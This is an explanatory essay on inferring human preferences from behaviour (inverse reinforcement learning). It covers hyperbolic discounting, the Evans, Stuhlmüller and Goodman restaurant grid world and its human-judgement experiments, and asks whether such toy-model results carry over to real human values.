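# Whether preference inference in grid worlds tells us about real human values

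## The basic model for inferring preferences from behaviour

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what someone wants from what they do. Economists do it when they estimate models of dynamic choice, computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and cognitive scientists call it inverse planning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine learning researchers separately arrived at nearly the same equations. Some work on agents who act against their own wishes uses grid worlds, which are small simulated maps of squares on which an agent moves step by step under fully known rules. Whether an inference that works on such a map also works on people depends a good deal on the model's assumptions.

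Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit, and go on to model such conflicts in a grid world with restaurants. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, estimate that 67.7% of American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit and 53.3% made an attempt, while only 8.8% succeeded. These figures come from survey answers, and some respondents may have given the answer they thought respectable. Still, an observer with only a record of cigarettes smoked would see little sign of the wish to quit beyond a few gaps. If the observer assumes that people mostly do what they want, they would infer from the record that the person wants to smoke.

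### A street map as a decision problem

A grid world can represent a neighbourhood as a grid of squares with a person walking through it. A *state* is the square on which the walker stands, and an *action* is a move, such as a step north. The *transition* function gives the chance of ending up on each square after each action. A step north always succeeds on an ordinary street but might fail one time in ten at a drawbridge. A *reward*, or utility, is the number that the model assigns to a state or action to represent how much the walker wants it. The states, actions, transition function and rewards make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the walker got there. A shop can carry a *terminal reward*, which the walker receives only on reaching the shop, at which point the episode ends.

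The walker chooses by expected utility, EU. Evans and his co-authors define it for an action a in state s as

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

where U is the reward for the action itself, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the walker will take there, and E is the average over both. The definition refers to itself. The value of this step depends on the value of the next, which depends on the one after, until the walker reaches a place where the episode ends. It also depends on what the walker expects to do later, and temptation will enter the model at exactly that point.

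A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest EU. Real people don't, so most models add *softmax noise*, under which better actions are more likely but not certain:

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, a))

C(a; s) is the probability of choosing a in state s, and α sets how reliably the walker picks the better action. Suppose two actions differ in expected utility by 0.2. With α = 0, the walker picks at random. It picks the better action 55% of the time with α = 1 and 88% of the time with α = 10, and this probability approaches 100% as α grows. Doubling every reward has the same effect on choices as doubling α, so α can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards.

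The formula doesn't specify what the noise represents. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume the person chooses perfectly well but for reasons the observer cannot see, such as a passing mood or an errand on the way. In the first Bayesian version of IRL, the noise represents errors in optimising. The difference may hardly matter for predicting choices, but it matters a lot for working out whether an odd choice was a mistake.

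Neither reading helps much with the smoker. Suppose every occasion is the same choice between smoking and not smoking, and the person smokes on 19 occasions out of 20. Under softmax, the odds of one action over another are exp(α × the difference in expected utility), so odds of 19 to 1 mean that smoking has the higher expected utility by 2.94/α. Because the better action is always more likely in this model, random error can account for the one occasion when the person doesn't smoke, but not for the 19 when they do. Unless there is a strong prior to the contrary, the model's estimate is therefore that this person prefers to smoke.

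### From actions back to rewards

So far we have started with a reward function and derived behaviour from it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the reverse problem of extracting the reward function from behaviour. In the standard set-up, the observer knows the states, actions and transitions, but not the rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a question of probability. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function R before seeing any behaviour, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

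P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀ | s₀, R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × …

Each factor after the prior is the softmax probability that someone with reward R would have taken the observed action in that state. Their product is the likelihood, which gives more weight to reward functions that make the observed actions more probable. To compute these factors, the program must solve the planning problem separately for each candidate R, which takes little computation on a small map. The result is a distribution over reward functions, which is more useful than a single answer because many rewards can fit the same behaviour.

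People seem to infer one another's preferences in a similar way. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe propose that human observers infer goals and beliefs from actions by inverting a model of a roughly rational planner. On that account, someone who sees a neighbour walk past two open bakeries to reach a third, and concludes that the neighbour prefers the third, is doing IRL.

Forecasting the smoker's next purchase doesn't require a reward, since one could copy the pattern of past purchases. One reason to infer the reward anyway is that patterns break when circumstances change. In a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell call the reward function, rather than the policy (the rule assigning an action to each state), the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If a street on the map is closed, the old policy may send the walker into a barrier, but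 a planner with the right reward finds another way to the same shop.

Economists rely on the same property. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that extrapolating from past purchases could not show what Danes would do under a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how a team that included Rust estimated the preferences of car owners under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates.

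The other reason is that a system meant to help someone needs to know what that person wants, and an accurate prediction of their behaviour may not reveal it. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* sets out a simple plan in which an AI system observes what the user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and then tries to improve the world according to those preferences. In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans imagine a long-term smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health effects or believes he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well, both in his actual life and in many imagined variations on it. But an assistant that acted on this theory would offer him cigarettes at random moments, when, as Steinhardt and Evans point out,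 he may not value smoking at all.

### Temptation as a matter of delay

The model needs to include a specific kind of error, usually one about time, to allow that Bob or the daily smoker may be acting against a preference.

Standard economic models discount the future exponentially, multiplying a reward by the same fraction for every period of delay, so delaying two rewards equally doesn't change which one a person prefers. For example, Crawford (2012) notes in *Behavioural Economics*, a set of Oxford lecture slides, that anyone who prefers 10 units of utility now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26.

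*Hyperbolic discounting* weights a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k determines how steeply value falls with delay. If k = 1 and delay is measured in weeks, 10 units now are worth more than 15 next week, which are worth only 7.5 today. If both rewards are delayed by another 25 weeks, the order reverses, with the larger worth 0.56 today and the smaller 0.38. This happens because a one-week wait halves a reward's value if it starts now but reduces it by less than 4% if it starts in week 25. So a person can sincerely plan to wait for the larger reward, then take the smaller one when it is close. Abandoning a plan without having learned anything new is called *dynamic inconsistency*.

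Discounting alone does not settle how such a person plans, because a plan includes a forecast of one's own later choices. Evans and colleagues write the expected utility with the delay d in it:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

When the agent actually acts, d is 0. The two kinds of agent differ only in how they predict a′, their next action:

- The *naive* agent draws a′ from C(s′, d + 1). It assumes that its later self will weigh rewards by their distance from today.
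- The *sophisticated* agent draws a′ from C(s′, 0). It knows that when the moment comes it will weigh rewards by their distance from that moment, as it does now.

The naive smoker goes to bed certain of quitting tomorrow, while the sophisticated smoker, who may want cigarettes just as much, keeps none in the house.

### Donuts or the cafe

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A donut shop is 3 steps from the start and worth 6, and a vegetarian cafe is 6 steps from the start and worth 14. The direct road to the cafe reaches a fork after 2 steps, where the donut shop is 1 step away and the cafe is 4. A longer route reaches the cafe in 8 steps and avoids the donut shop. Let k = 1, with each step adding 1 to the delay, and let α be large enough for now that noise can be ignored.

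| Where the walker stands | Donut shop | Cafe, direct road | Cafe, detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/(1+3) = 1.5 | 14/(1+6) = 2.0 | 14/(1+8) = 1.56 |
| At the fork | 6/(1+1) = 3.0 | 14/(1+4) = 2.8 | – |

At the start, the cafe is worth 2.0 to the naive walker and the donuts 1.5. The walker plans its choice at the fork using delays counted from the start, so it expects to still prefer the cafe there and sets out for it. Two steps later, it reaches the fork and counts delays from there, which makes the donuts worth 3.0 and the cafe 2.8. It eats the donuts, although it has learned nothing new and neither reward has changed.

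The sophisticated walker predicts the choice at the fork by setting the delay back to 0 there. Donuts would then be worth 3.0 against 2.8 for the alternative, so the walker concludes that the direct road ends in donuts. From the start, donuts at a delay of 3 are worth only 1.5, while the detour is worth 1.56, so the walker takes the detour.

A sophisticated walker takes the detour only if the cafe's value falls in a narrow range, which helps inference. Suppose the donuts are worth 6 and k is 1. If the cafe is worth less than 13.5, the detour isn't worth the extra steps and the walker goes for donuts. If it is worth more than 15, the walker prefers the cafe even at the fork, so there is no temptation to avoid and the direct road is fine. An observer who sees the detour, and who somehow knows k and the value of the donuts, can therefore infer that the cafe is worth between 13.5 and 15. For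 a naive walker who sets out for the cafe but gives in to the donuts, the range is wider, from 10.5 to 15.

The sophisticated walker takes the long way round only if its choices are also fairly reliable. Its forecast of its own behaviour includes random errors, and an error at the fork would lead it past the donuts to the cafe. If the chance of that error is more than one in nine, the direct road is the better choice. With these numbers, that happens when α falls below about 10.

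To run the example in reverse, suppose an observer sees someone walk to the fork and turn in at the donut shop. This is also the shortest way to the donuts, so a person who simply liked donuts best would take the same path. The observer considers only the choice at the fork, with α = 1, and starts out thinking the person is equally likely to be a donut lover (donuts 14, cafe 6) or a cafe lover (donuts 6, cafe 14), neither of whom discounts. The donut lover would turn in almost every time and the cafe lover about once in 3,000, so a single observation all but rules out the cafe lover.

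Suppose the observer also considers a third candidate, a cafe lover with the same rewards who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and turns in 55% of the time. If all three candidates have the same prior, the same observed path now gives a probability of about 35% that the person prefers the cafe, up from about 0.03%. This result also depends on how likely the observer thought temptation was beforehand. If the hyperbolic discounter has a prior of 10% and the other two split the rest equally, the probability drops to 11%.

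## The restaurant grid world and its experiments

In the donut example, a walker who gives in to temptation at the fork takes the same path as someone who likes donuts best. Evans and colleagues drew a map on which these two people would behave differently. The map has a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Chain Store. One branch, D1, is slightly nearer the starting point, while the other, D2, is on the shortest road to the cafe. A longer road leads to the cafe without passing D2.

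Alice, an invented walker, heads for the cafe by the shortest road but turns off at D2, a donut shop, and eats there. If the chain's two branches, D1 and D2, are equally good, this path is inefficient whichever food she prefers, because a donut lover would have gone to D1 and a cafe lover would have kept walking. But a naive hyperbolic discounter might well take it. Beth, a sophisticated discounter with similar preferences, takes the longer road to avoid D2. Without that road, she would go straight to D1 or, if she liked the cafe enough, walk past D2, correctly believing she could resist it.

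The extra branch also means that fewer cafe values produce Alice's path. In the earlier example, with donuts worth 6 and k = 1, a naive walker set out for the cafe and then gave in if the cafe was worth between 10.5 and 15. With another donut shop 2 steps from the start, the range shrinks to between 14 and 15, because the cafe now has to be more appealing at the start than a nearer donut shop. The narrower range affects how the program compares temptation with other explanations of the same path.

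### What the program infers

Each restaurant has an *immediate* utility, received on arrival, and a *delayed* utility, received one time step later. For example, a donut might be worth 10 on arrival and −4 a step later, for a total of 6. With k = 1, it is worth 3.67 to a walker one step away, compared with 3 for a donut that delivers all 6 on arrival. From ten steps away the two are nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. The split lets the model represent food that is especially tempting up close. Evans and colleagues count a walker as preferring the restaurant with the higher total before discounting.

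The program infers five things about the walker together, which the paper writes as θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α):

- p(s) is what the walker believes about the world, such as the probability that the Noodle Shop is open.
- U is the set of utilities.
- Y is the agent's type, which can be non-discounting, naive or sophisticated.
- k is the discount rate.
- α is the softmax parameter.

The walker updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as it sees more of the neighbourhood. For example, if it thinks the Noodle Shop is probably open, it may set out for it, then go elsewhere when it finds the shop closed.

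Evans and his co-authors use independent uniform priors on bounded intervals. Every value of k within its interval starts out equally probable, for instance, and knowing k gives no information about the utilities. The program replaces each continuous quantity with a grid of separate values and computes the probability of the observed path for every combination, using dynamic programming to avoid repeating calculations. Because the prior is flat, a combination that makes the path twice as probable as another gets twice the posterior probability. The probability that the walker prefers the cafe is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all the combinations in which the cafe has the higher total.

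This calculation is exact for the chosen grid, and feasible because the problem is small. Even so, there are nine parameters: two utilities for each of three restaurants, one uncertain belief, k and α. Ten values for each parameter would give a billion combinations for every type of agent.

Even a uniform prior favours explanations that work for a wide range of values. If the cafe's utility could lie anywhere from 0 to 20, the range from 14 to 15 would have 5% of the prior probability, so an explanation that needs the utility to fall in that range would start out less probable than one that works for a wider range.

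### Three inferences from short walks

The simplest case assumes that Alice knows which shops are open and that the two donut branches are identical. From her path, the program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the cafe must again be worth more to her than the donuts, but not by enough for her to resist them. A program that allowed only random error would have to treat her turn at D2, or her failure to go to D1, as an accident.

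For Beth's path, Evans and colleagues drop the assumption that the walker knows everything. Suppose the Noodle Shop is closed and the walker may not know it. She might have taken the long road to avoid donuts, or she might have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. If she was confident that the shop was open, the path is most probable when noodles have a high utility. If she did not think it was open, her taste for noodles makes no difference to the path, so the path gives no evidence about it.

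As before, Beth's detour makes sense only for a limited range of cafe utilities, and that range depends on her discount rate, k. The program assigns the path the highest probability when the utility and k are in balance, so the path gives more information about their combination than about either number separately.

The most striking of the inferences uses three walks by the same agent on slightly different maps, one with a closed road and another with a third donut branch. The agent takes Beth's long road to the cafe once and ends up at a donut store twice, yet the program gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. The long detour is hard to explain if the agent likes donuts best, whereas a discounter who likes the cafe best would still eat donuts when it could not avoid passing them.

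If its model of the agent leaves out time inconsistency, the same method infers a preference for donuts and has to attribute the detour to noise. It then spreads its predictions of the agent's next choices over many possibilities.

From the three walks, the program infers that the cafe is probably better than the donuts, the opposite of what counting meals would suggest, but it puts the probability at only 0.59. If the two have the same prior, this probability starts at 0.5, so the walks change the odds by a factor of only about 1.4. The paper gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.05 around 0.59, but it's not clear what the interval measures, since exact enumeration has no sampling error. The figure also depends on the prior for noise, and is higher when that prior makes high noise less probable.

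### Asking people to explain the same walks

Alice and Beth are fictional, so nobody could ask them what they wanted. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to interpret the walks, assuming that most people are good at this when the setting is simple and familiar. In *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a grant report published by the Future of Life Institute, Kumar (2016) explains that the team treated human judgements as a "gold standard" because preference-learning algorithms were still so primitive. The team recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

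In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had seen two earlier episodes suggesting that the walker preferred the cafe. They then rated four explanations for the path from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation received the highest average rating for Alice's path, and avoiding temptation received the highest for Beth's.

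Subjects in the Evans and colleagues study also rated explanations that the model had no good way to express. One was that the walker wanted variety after eating at the cafe earlier. The model can't represent this, because a restaurant's utility stays the same whatever the walker ate last time. Another was that Beth liked a long walk, but the model attaches utility to the restaurants, not to walking. The explanations came from a pilot study in which people wrote their own accounts of the walks, and the four that subjects rated were among the most frequent.

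The high ratings for temptation are good evidence that people find it a natural explanation, but weaker evidence that they would think of it unprompted after seeing a single path. The earlier episodes had already suggested that the cafe was the favourite, which made a simple liking for donuts less plausible, and temptation was on the list of explanations people rated.

The second experiment removed both kinds of help. Thirty-one people saw a version of Alice's path and 40 saw a version of Beth's, with no earlier episodes and no assurance that the walker was well informed. In Alice's case the two donut branches could now differ in quality, and in Beth's the Noodle Shop was closed. Subjects wrote explanations in their own words, and the researchers sorted these into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". The main explanations had counterparts in the model:

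| What a subject might write | What it means in the model |
|---|---|
| The walker didn't know that the nearer donut store was open | The walker gives less than a 0.15 probability that D1 is open |
| The walker thought that the Noodle Shop was open | The walker gives more than a 0.85 probability that it is open |
| The walker likes the farther donut store better | D2 has a higher utility than D1 |
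| The walker gave in to temptation, or avoided it | The agent is naive, or sophisticated |

Few explanations fell into "other", so the model could represent most of what people wrote. Evans and colleagues also report that the three highest-scoring categories for each path were the same for people and the model. With only four categories, this is a fairly easy test to pass, since it only requires "other" to come last in both rankings. The order of temptation, false belief and preference may still have differed between people and the model.

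The two sets of scores also measure different things. The human score is the share of people's explanations that fall in a category, while the model's score is the probability of the path given that kind of explanation, rescaled so that the scores add up to one. The model's score leaves out how common people think temptation or ignorance is to begin with, which their answers presumably reflect. The samples were also small. If a third of the 31 people who saw Alice's path gave the same type of explanation, the 95% margin of error on that share would be about 17 percentage points.

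False belief and preference scored higher than time inconsistency in this experiment. According to the paper, this is because even a naive or sophisticated walker would take these paths only if the utilities fell within a narrow range. A mistaken belief about the nearest donut store explains Alice's path under many more combinations of utilities. So subjects rated temptation highest when they already had reason to think the walker liked the cafe, but not when they saw one path without that background.

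### Donuts twice, the cafe once

Fifty other people saw the three episodes in which the agent chose donuts twice, and judged which food it preferred. Evans and colleagues report that 54% chose the cafe, with a 95% interval of 47% to 61%, and compare this with the model's 59%. They describe the result as a majority for the cafe, but the interval includes an even split.

The interval also appears too narrow. For a share of 54% among 50 people, the usual binomial formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46/50), or about 14 points, so the interval should run from roughly 40% to 68%. Seven points is about one standard error, which may be what the authors reported by mistake. If each subject gave one answer, 27 chose the cafe and 23 chose donuts, so the result would have been a tie if two people had switched to donuts.

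The result counts against the simple rule that people assume someone likes best whatever that person chooses most often. Under that rule, nearly everyone would have said donuts, and about half did not. But we would also expect an even split if many subjects found the episodes confusing and guessed, so their answers to this one question can't show whether they were reasoning about temptation.

Evans and colleagues fill that gap with the earlier experiments, which they take to show that people explain the long road as a sophisticated planner's way of avoiding donuts. The ratings from the 120 subjects support this. The free explanations support it less well, since temptation was a less common explanation than false belief or preference. However, the Noodle Shop was closed in that version of the map, which made a false belief easier to imagine.

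It isn't obvious that the 54% and the 59% should match, because the model's figure is a degree of belief and the other is a share of subjects. If every subject had held the model's degree of belief and given the more probable answer, all 50 would have chosen the cafe. A share near 59% would follow if people gave each answer as often as they thought it was true, or if their beliefs happened to differ in a way that produced that split. The closeness of the two numbers is therefore weak evidence that people and the program reason alike.

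### Hikers, habits and forgetfulness

Hyperbolic discounting is one of many ways people fall short of perfect planning. *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), a companion workshop paper by the same team, applies the method to several others. Kumar lists procrastination, planning with only a few simulations, and two forms of short-sightedness.

In Evans and colleagues' simulation case, a hiker named John chooses between a tall peak and a short one. The tall peak is more spectacular but carries a small chance of disaster. John knows the chance, but instead of calculating the expected utility exactly, he imagines the trip N times and averages the results. If the chance of disaster is 1% and he imagines ten trips, he will imagine no disasters about 90% of the time.

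Suppose the short peak is worth 100 to John and a disaster is worth −1,000. An observer who sees him climb the tall peak and assumes exact planning must conclude that the tall peak is worth at least 111 to him if the risk of disaster is 1%, 222 if it is 10%, and 1,200 if it is 50%. An observer who allows for imagined trips can instead suppose that John never pictured the accident, so the tall peak need only be worth more than 100. The team gave N a broad prior in their model and allowed for behaviour indistinguishable from exact planning, so they did not assume in advance that John was careless.

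Short-sightedness matters most when trying something new could bring benefits later. A planner with *simple myopia*, as Evans and colleagues define it, ignores all rewards and penalties after a certain time. One with a *bounded value of information* counts later rewards but ignores the value of anything it would learn after a certain time. Either could explain why a person keeps returning to a familiar restaurant, A, and never tries a new one, B.

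Suppose, using invented numbers, that the person has ten meals to plan and thinks B is equally likely to be worth 8 or nothing per meal. If A is worth less than about 7.3 per meal, a perfect planner would try B once, then stay if it was good and return to A if it wasn't. An observer who assumes perfect planning therefore infers that someone who never tries B values A at about 7.3 or more. But a myopic diner, who considers only the next meal, would never try B if A were worth anything above B's average of 4.

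In these cases the error from assuming a perfect planner can grow without limit, as it does for the hiker when the risk rises. Evans (2017), in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, makes the general claim that there are simple decision problems in which ordinary IRL makes arbitrarily large mistakes about a biased agent, while a version that includes the bias can recover the true preferences. This result is encouraging about what the method can do, but it doesn't show how often real decisions have this form or whether an observer will know which biases to include.

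Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan then turned the models into an online textbook, agentmodels.org. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Evans worked, announced it as a guide to building richer models of human planning. Readers can edit and run the examples in their browser using WebPPL, the probabilistic programming language the researchers had used for the restaurant model. A researcher specifies how an agent plans, including any flaws, and WebPPL's inference routines infer the agent's preferences from its choices. The researcher can add a bias by changing the planning part of the program, without changing the inference method.

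One chapter, reproduced in StampyAI's collection of writing on AI alignment, returns to the daily smoker who wants to quit, here called Fred. It discusses whether a false belief could explain why he keeps smoking. A false belief is an unlikely explanation, because Fred knows the health effects and what the cravings are like. A craving also changes what he wants without giving him new evidence about the world.

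The textbook distinguishes cognitive *biases*, such as Fred's, from cognitive *bounds*, the limits on memory and computing time that affect any realistic agent. Someone who walks around a large city for the first time will forget where most of the restaurants were, and a few days later may take an inefficient route to one or miss it altogether. An observer who assumes perfect memory could mistake this for a lack of interest in the restaurant.

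People can also choose badly because they are still learning, and researchers have only recently begun to analyse this case in general terms. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone improve with practice. They consider learners whose average shortfall against the best policy shrinks to zero over time, and learners whose behaviour settles into the optimal softmax pattern. They prove guarantees about what the observer can learn with some inference methods, and show that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

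Evans and colleagues call their restaurant model a first step. Their two priorities for further work are to apply the approach to more realistic domains and to develop a standard for judging the algorithms that doesn't rely on other people's guesses about what someone prefers. The project summary that Kumar reproduces had proposed addressing both by running the algorithms on real-world data and comparing their inferences with people's judgements about their own preferences.

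## What it would mean for the results to hold outside the grid

*External validity* is the extent to which a finding holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. In a drug trial, the finding might be that a pill lowers blood pressure, and doctors want to know whether it will do the same for patients who weren't in the trial. The finding is harder to identify in preference inference, because fitting a model to someone's behaviour produces a forecast of their choices, a few parameters such as the discount rate k, and a reward function, and any of these could carry over to a new setting without the others.

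### Prediction, traits and values

The least demanding claim is that the fitted model predicts the same person's behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model fitted to someone's lunch choices in one neighbourhood would predict where they eat in another.

A stronger claim is that the model's parameters measure the same trait in both settings. Suppose a program estimates from a person's walks past donut shops that k is 1, with delay counted in minutes. If k measured this person's patience in general, they would rather have $1 now than $10,000 next week, because a week is 10,080 minutes and the formula divides the later reward by 10,081. Hardly anyone is that impatient. The estimate may still predict this person's behavior near donut shops very well.

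An assistant that acts on someone's behalf depends on a different claim, that the inferred reward is what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans describe a case where prediction succeeds but this claim is false. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly. It would predict new data just as well if the person took on another such project. But an assistant that relied on the inferred reward would find this person more boring tasks.

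A system that understood the goal could predict all 100 days, but with just two mistakes about when the person would work, it would score 98%, below the system that had the person's values backwards. Closer observation might favour the right explanation, since people who study for an exam study differently from people who enjoy studying. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they give a counterexample from language modelling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet models that treated a sentence as little more than a chain of words were better at predicting the next word. A model closer to the real mechanism can therefore still predict less accurately. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, which here would mean day 100.

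A program can also infer someone's preferences correctly and still wrongly predict what they will do. For example, it might correctly infer that someone likes vegetarian cafes best, then predict that they will eat at one in an unfamiliar town, when they don't know the cafe exists.

Two other problems can arise even within the original setting. The reward may not be *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it uniquely under the model's assumptions. The model may also be *misspecified*, meaning that the true explanation is not among those it allows.

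### The argument from simulated agents to people

On a grid, researchers can write a reward into a simulated agent and check whether the program finds it. Nobody can do this with a person, because, as Steinhardt and Evans stress, human reward functions are never directly observed. To get from the grid to human values, one needs an argument along these lines:

1. The method recovers the rewards of simulated agents.
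2. People behave like some agent in the model class, which is the set of agents the program considers.
3. An observer can specify the world a person acts in and the options the person has.
4. What people care about fits a stable reward on outcomes.
5. The reward that the method recovers is what the person values.

If all five are true, the method can recover human values from human behaviour.

The evidence is strongest for recovering preferences in simulation. Kumar reports that the algorithm inferred preferences accurately in the restaurant scenarios, although its estimates were still far from certain after three walks. More walks on well-chosen maps should reduce that uncertainty, provided the walker is one of the types of agent included in the program.

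For people, that condition is much harder to meet. The restaurant model, for example, leaves out anyone who wants something different from yesterday's lunch. A class that contains an agent only roughly like the person may not be enough, since *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

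The premise about the person's world is true on the restaurant map because the researchers drew the map and know every square, shop and possible move. Outside the grid, even what counts as an action can be unclear. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a program that learns from a video of two pilots, one of whom is attacked and hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of what the pilot values depends on what went on in his mind beforehand, which the video doesn't show. Labelling the blow as an action like any other assumes that it is such evidence. People may also misunderstand their own world. According to the grant proposal that Kumar reproduces, humans often don't know the causal structure of their environment, unlike the agents in MDP models.

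The restaurant model also assumes that each shop is worth the same on every visit, however the walker got there. In their conference slides, Evans and colleagues call the reward function an "enduring cause" of behaviour. But if a person's reward function changed as often as their habits, inferring it from those habits would be less useful.

The first four premises could be true of a long-term smoker but the last one could be false. Watching the person smoke more wouldn't settle whether they value smoking, so some of the evidence for the last premise has to come from somewhere else.

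The premises can also hold for some choices and not others, so the method could work for choosing lunch but fail for deciding whether to emigrate. An observer might be able to list every place to eat within ten minutes of an office, and the workers' tastes may change little over a year. It would be much harder to list the options of someone considering emigration, or to assume that they will want the same things afterwards. The project's more ambitious question, in the grant proposal, was whether the approach could let an AI system learn the entirety of human values. That would require the premises to hold for nearly everything people care about.

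### Human judges as the standard

The program's agreement with the human judges in the restaurant experiments shows that it matches the way ordinary people explain one another's behaviour. This agreement is evidence about values only if ordinary people's judgements are right, at least in simple cases.

Evans and colleagues assumed, plausibly, that people are good at inferring preferences in simple and familiar settings. People who misjudge what a friend wants for lunch usually hear about it, so they have had years of correction. They get much less practice with rare and complicated choices, and someone who can tell why a friend avoided the donut shop may have no idea why that friend left her job.

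What we can learn from the program's agreement with the judges depends on how accurate the judges are. Suppose each case has two possible answers and the program agrees with the judges 90% of the time. If the judges are right in 80% of cases, the program's accuracy must be between 70% and 90%. If the judges are right only half the time, the program's accuracy is between 40% and 60%, so the same 90% agreement is almost no evidence that the program is accurate. In the restaurant experiments, nobody could measure the judges' accuracy, because the walkers were invented.

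The program and the judges may also agree and both be wrong. Suppose a real person sets out for the cafe, changes her mind on the way for no particular reason and has a donut. The restaurant model cannot represent a change of mind, so it may well attribute her choice to temptation. Many observers might do the same, since temptation is a familiar explanation for eating a donut.

One could ask the person instead, but self-reports also have limits. According to the conference slides, people act on preferences they cannot report quantitatively, as in skilled driving. A driver may be able to say that she likes a smooth ride and hates being late, but not how many minutes she would give up to avoid one hard stop. Her driving may be better evidence of that trade-off than anything she could say.

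### What a toy model can show

Simple models have taught people things about the world before, so these results shouldn't be dismissed just because nobody lives on a grid. One of the best-known of these models also uses a grid. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), the economist Thomas Schelling asks readers to put dimes and pennies on a board of 8 by 8 squares, leaving some empty. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise, the reader moves it to the nearest empty square that meets this condition, and continues until every coin meets it. The board usually ends up sharply segregated, even though the rule requires only a third of a coin's neighbours to be of its own kind.

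In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) asks how a model like this can tell us anything about real cities. On a modest reading, Schelling's board is a counterexample. It shows that segregation can arise without deliberate policy or strong prejudice, though many people had thought it required one or the other. Sugden thinks Schelling meant to do more than this, because Schelling spends so much time on real cases, such as how baseball players choose tables in a training camp cafeteria. On Sugden's account, the model describes an imaginary city that could have been real, and readers who find it credible have some reason to infer that similar causes operate in actual cities. The inference is inductive, like expecting Cleveland to be segregated because Baltimore and Philadelphia are.

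Sugden compares a credible model to a realistic novel, whose characters never existed but behave as such people would. The model's assumptions should fit together and fit what we know about causes in the real world, but they needn't describe any actual place. Much of the restaurant model passes this test. People walk past donut shops on the way to healthier food, and psychologists and economists have studied temptation for decades. The naive walker is less convincing. Sugden is suspicious of models that assume extreme rationality in one context and limited rationality in another for no apparent reason. The naive walker updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and weighs up every route, but it never expects to break a plan, even one it has broken many times before. Evans and colleagues have a reason for this mixture, since it lets them study a single flaw, but real people who struggle to resist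 donuts probably also make mistakes in some of these calculations.

Sugden's account also fits preference inference quite closely. One pattern of reasoning he describes is *abduction*, or inferring causes from effects. In the model, temptation makes a walker turn off at the second donut shop. If a real person does the same, that is some reason to think temptation was the cause. How strong the reason is depends on how similar the model is to the real world. Hoyningen-Huene, in *Sugden on Economic Models*, accepts that the inference needs a significant similarity, but calls the induction itself only "putative".

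Even from a credible model, we may learn little about how strong a preference is. Sugden points out that Schelling's board becomes segregated whatever share of unlike neighbours the coins are set to tolerate, as long as there is some limit. Someone who found a segregated city and reasoned backwards through the model could infer that the residents had some preference about their neighbours, but not whether it was mild or strong. An assistant that has to weigh a person's health against their enjoyment of donuts needs to know how strongly the person values each.

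### One counterexample or five premises

The examples and experiments have a modest goal. According to the conference slides, they are meant to show that ignoring biases leads to mistakes about preferences, and that these mistakes occur in simple, uncontrived, everyday scenarios. One realistic counterexample is enough to establish this negative claim.

Evans and colleagues' procrastination example is a good candidate for a result that holds outside the grid. A friend's paper is due in eight days, and someone can promise to comment on it. Promising takes almost no effort, but writing the comments takes a tedious day, with a utility of −1. Each day after that until the deadline, the helper gets a utility of R from having helped. Someone who promises on the first day and writes the comments on the second gets six days of R, so a perfect planner does the work if R is more than about 1/6, and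 otherwise never promises. If someone promises and then does nothing all week, an observer who assumes perfect planning, apart from random error, has to treat the behaviour as noise and will tend to conclude that the person cares little about helping.

But a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 and R = 0.9 (more than five times the perfect planner's threshold) would also behave this way. On the day after the promise, starting now has a discounted value of 0.43 and starting tomorrow has one of 0.48, so the discounter puts the work off, and does the same the next day. By the end of the week, too few days remain for the work to seem worth doing.

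Most people have made or received a promise like that, so it would be hard to call the case contrived. But it doesn't show how common such mistakes are or how much harm they do.

The same example gives much weaker support to the positive claim, that modelling the bias recovers what the person wants. In the team's simulation, the model that allowed for discounting gave a higher estimate of R than the model that assumed perfect planning, but both estimates were low. If the person cared a great deal about helping, the better model would still have underestimated how much.

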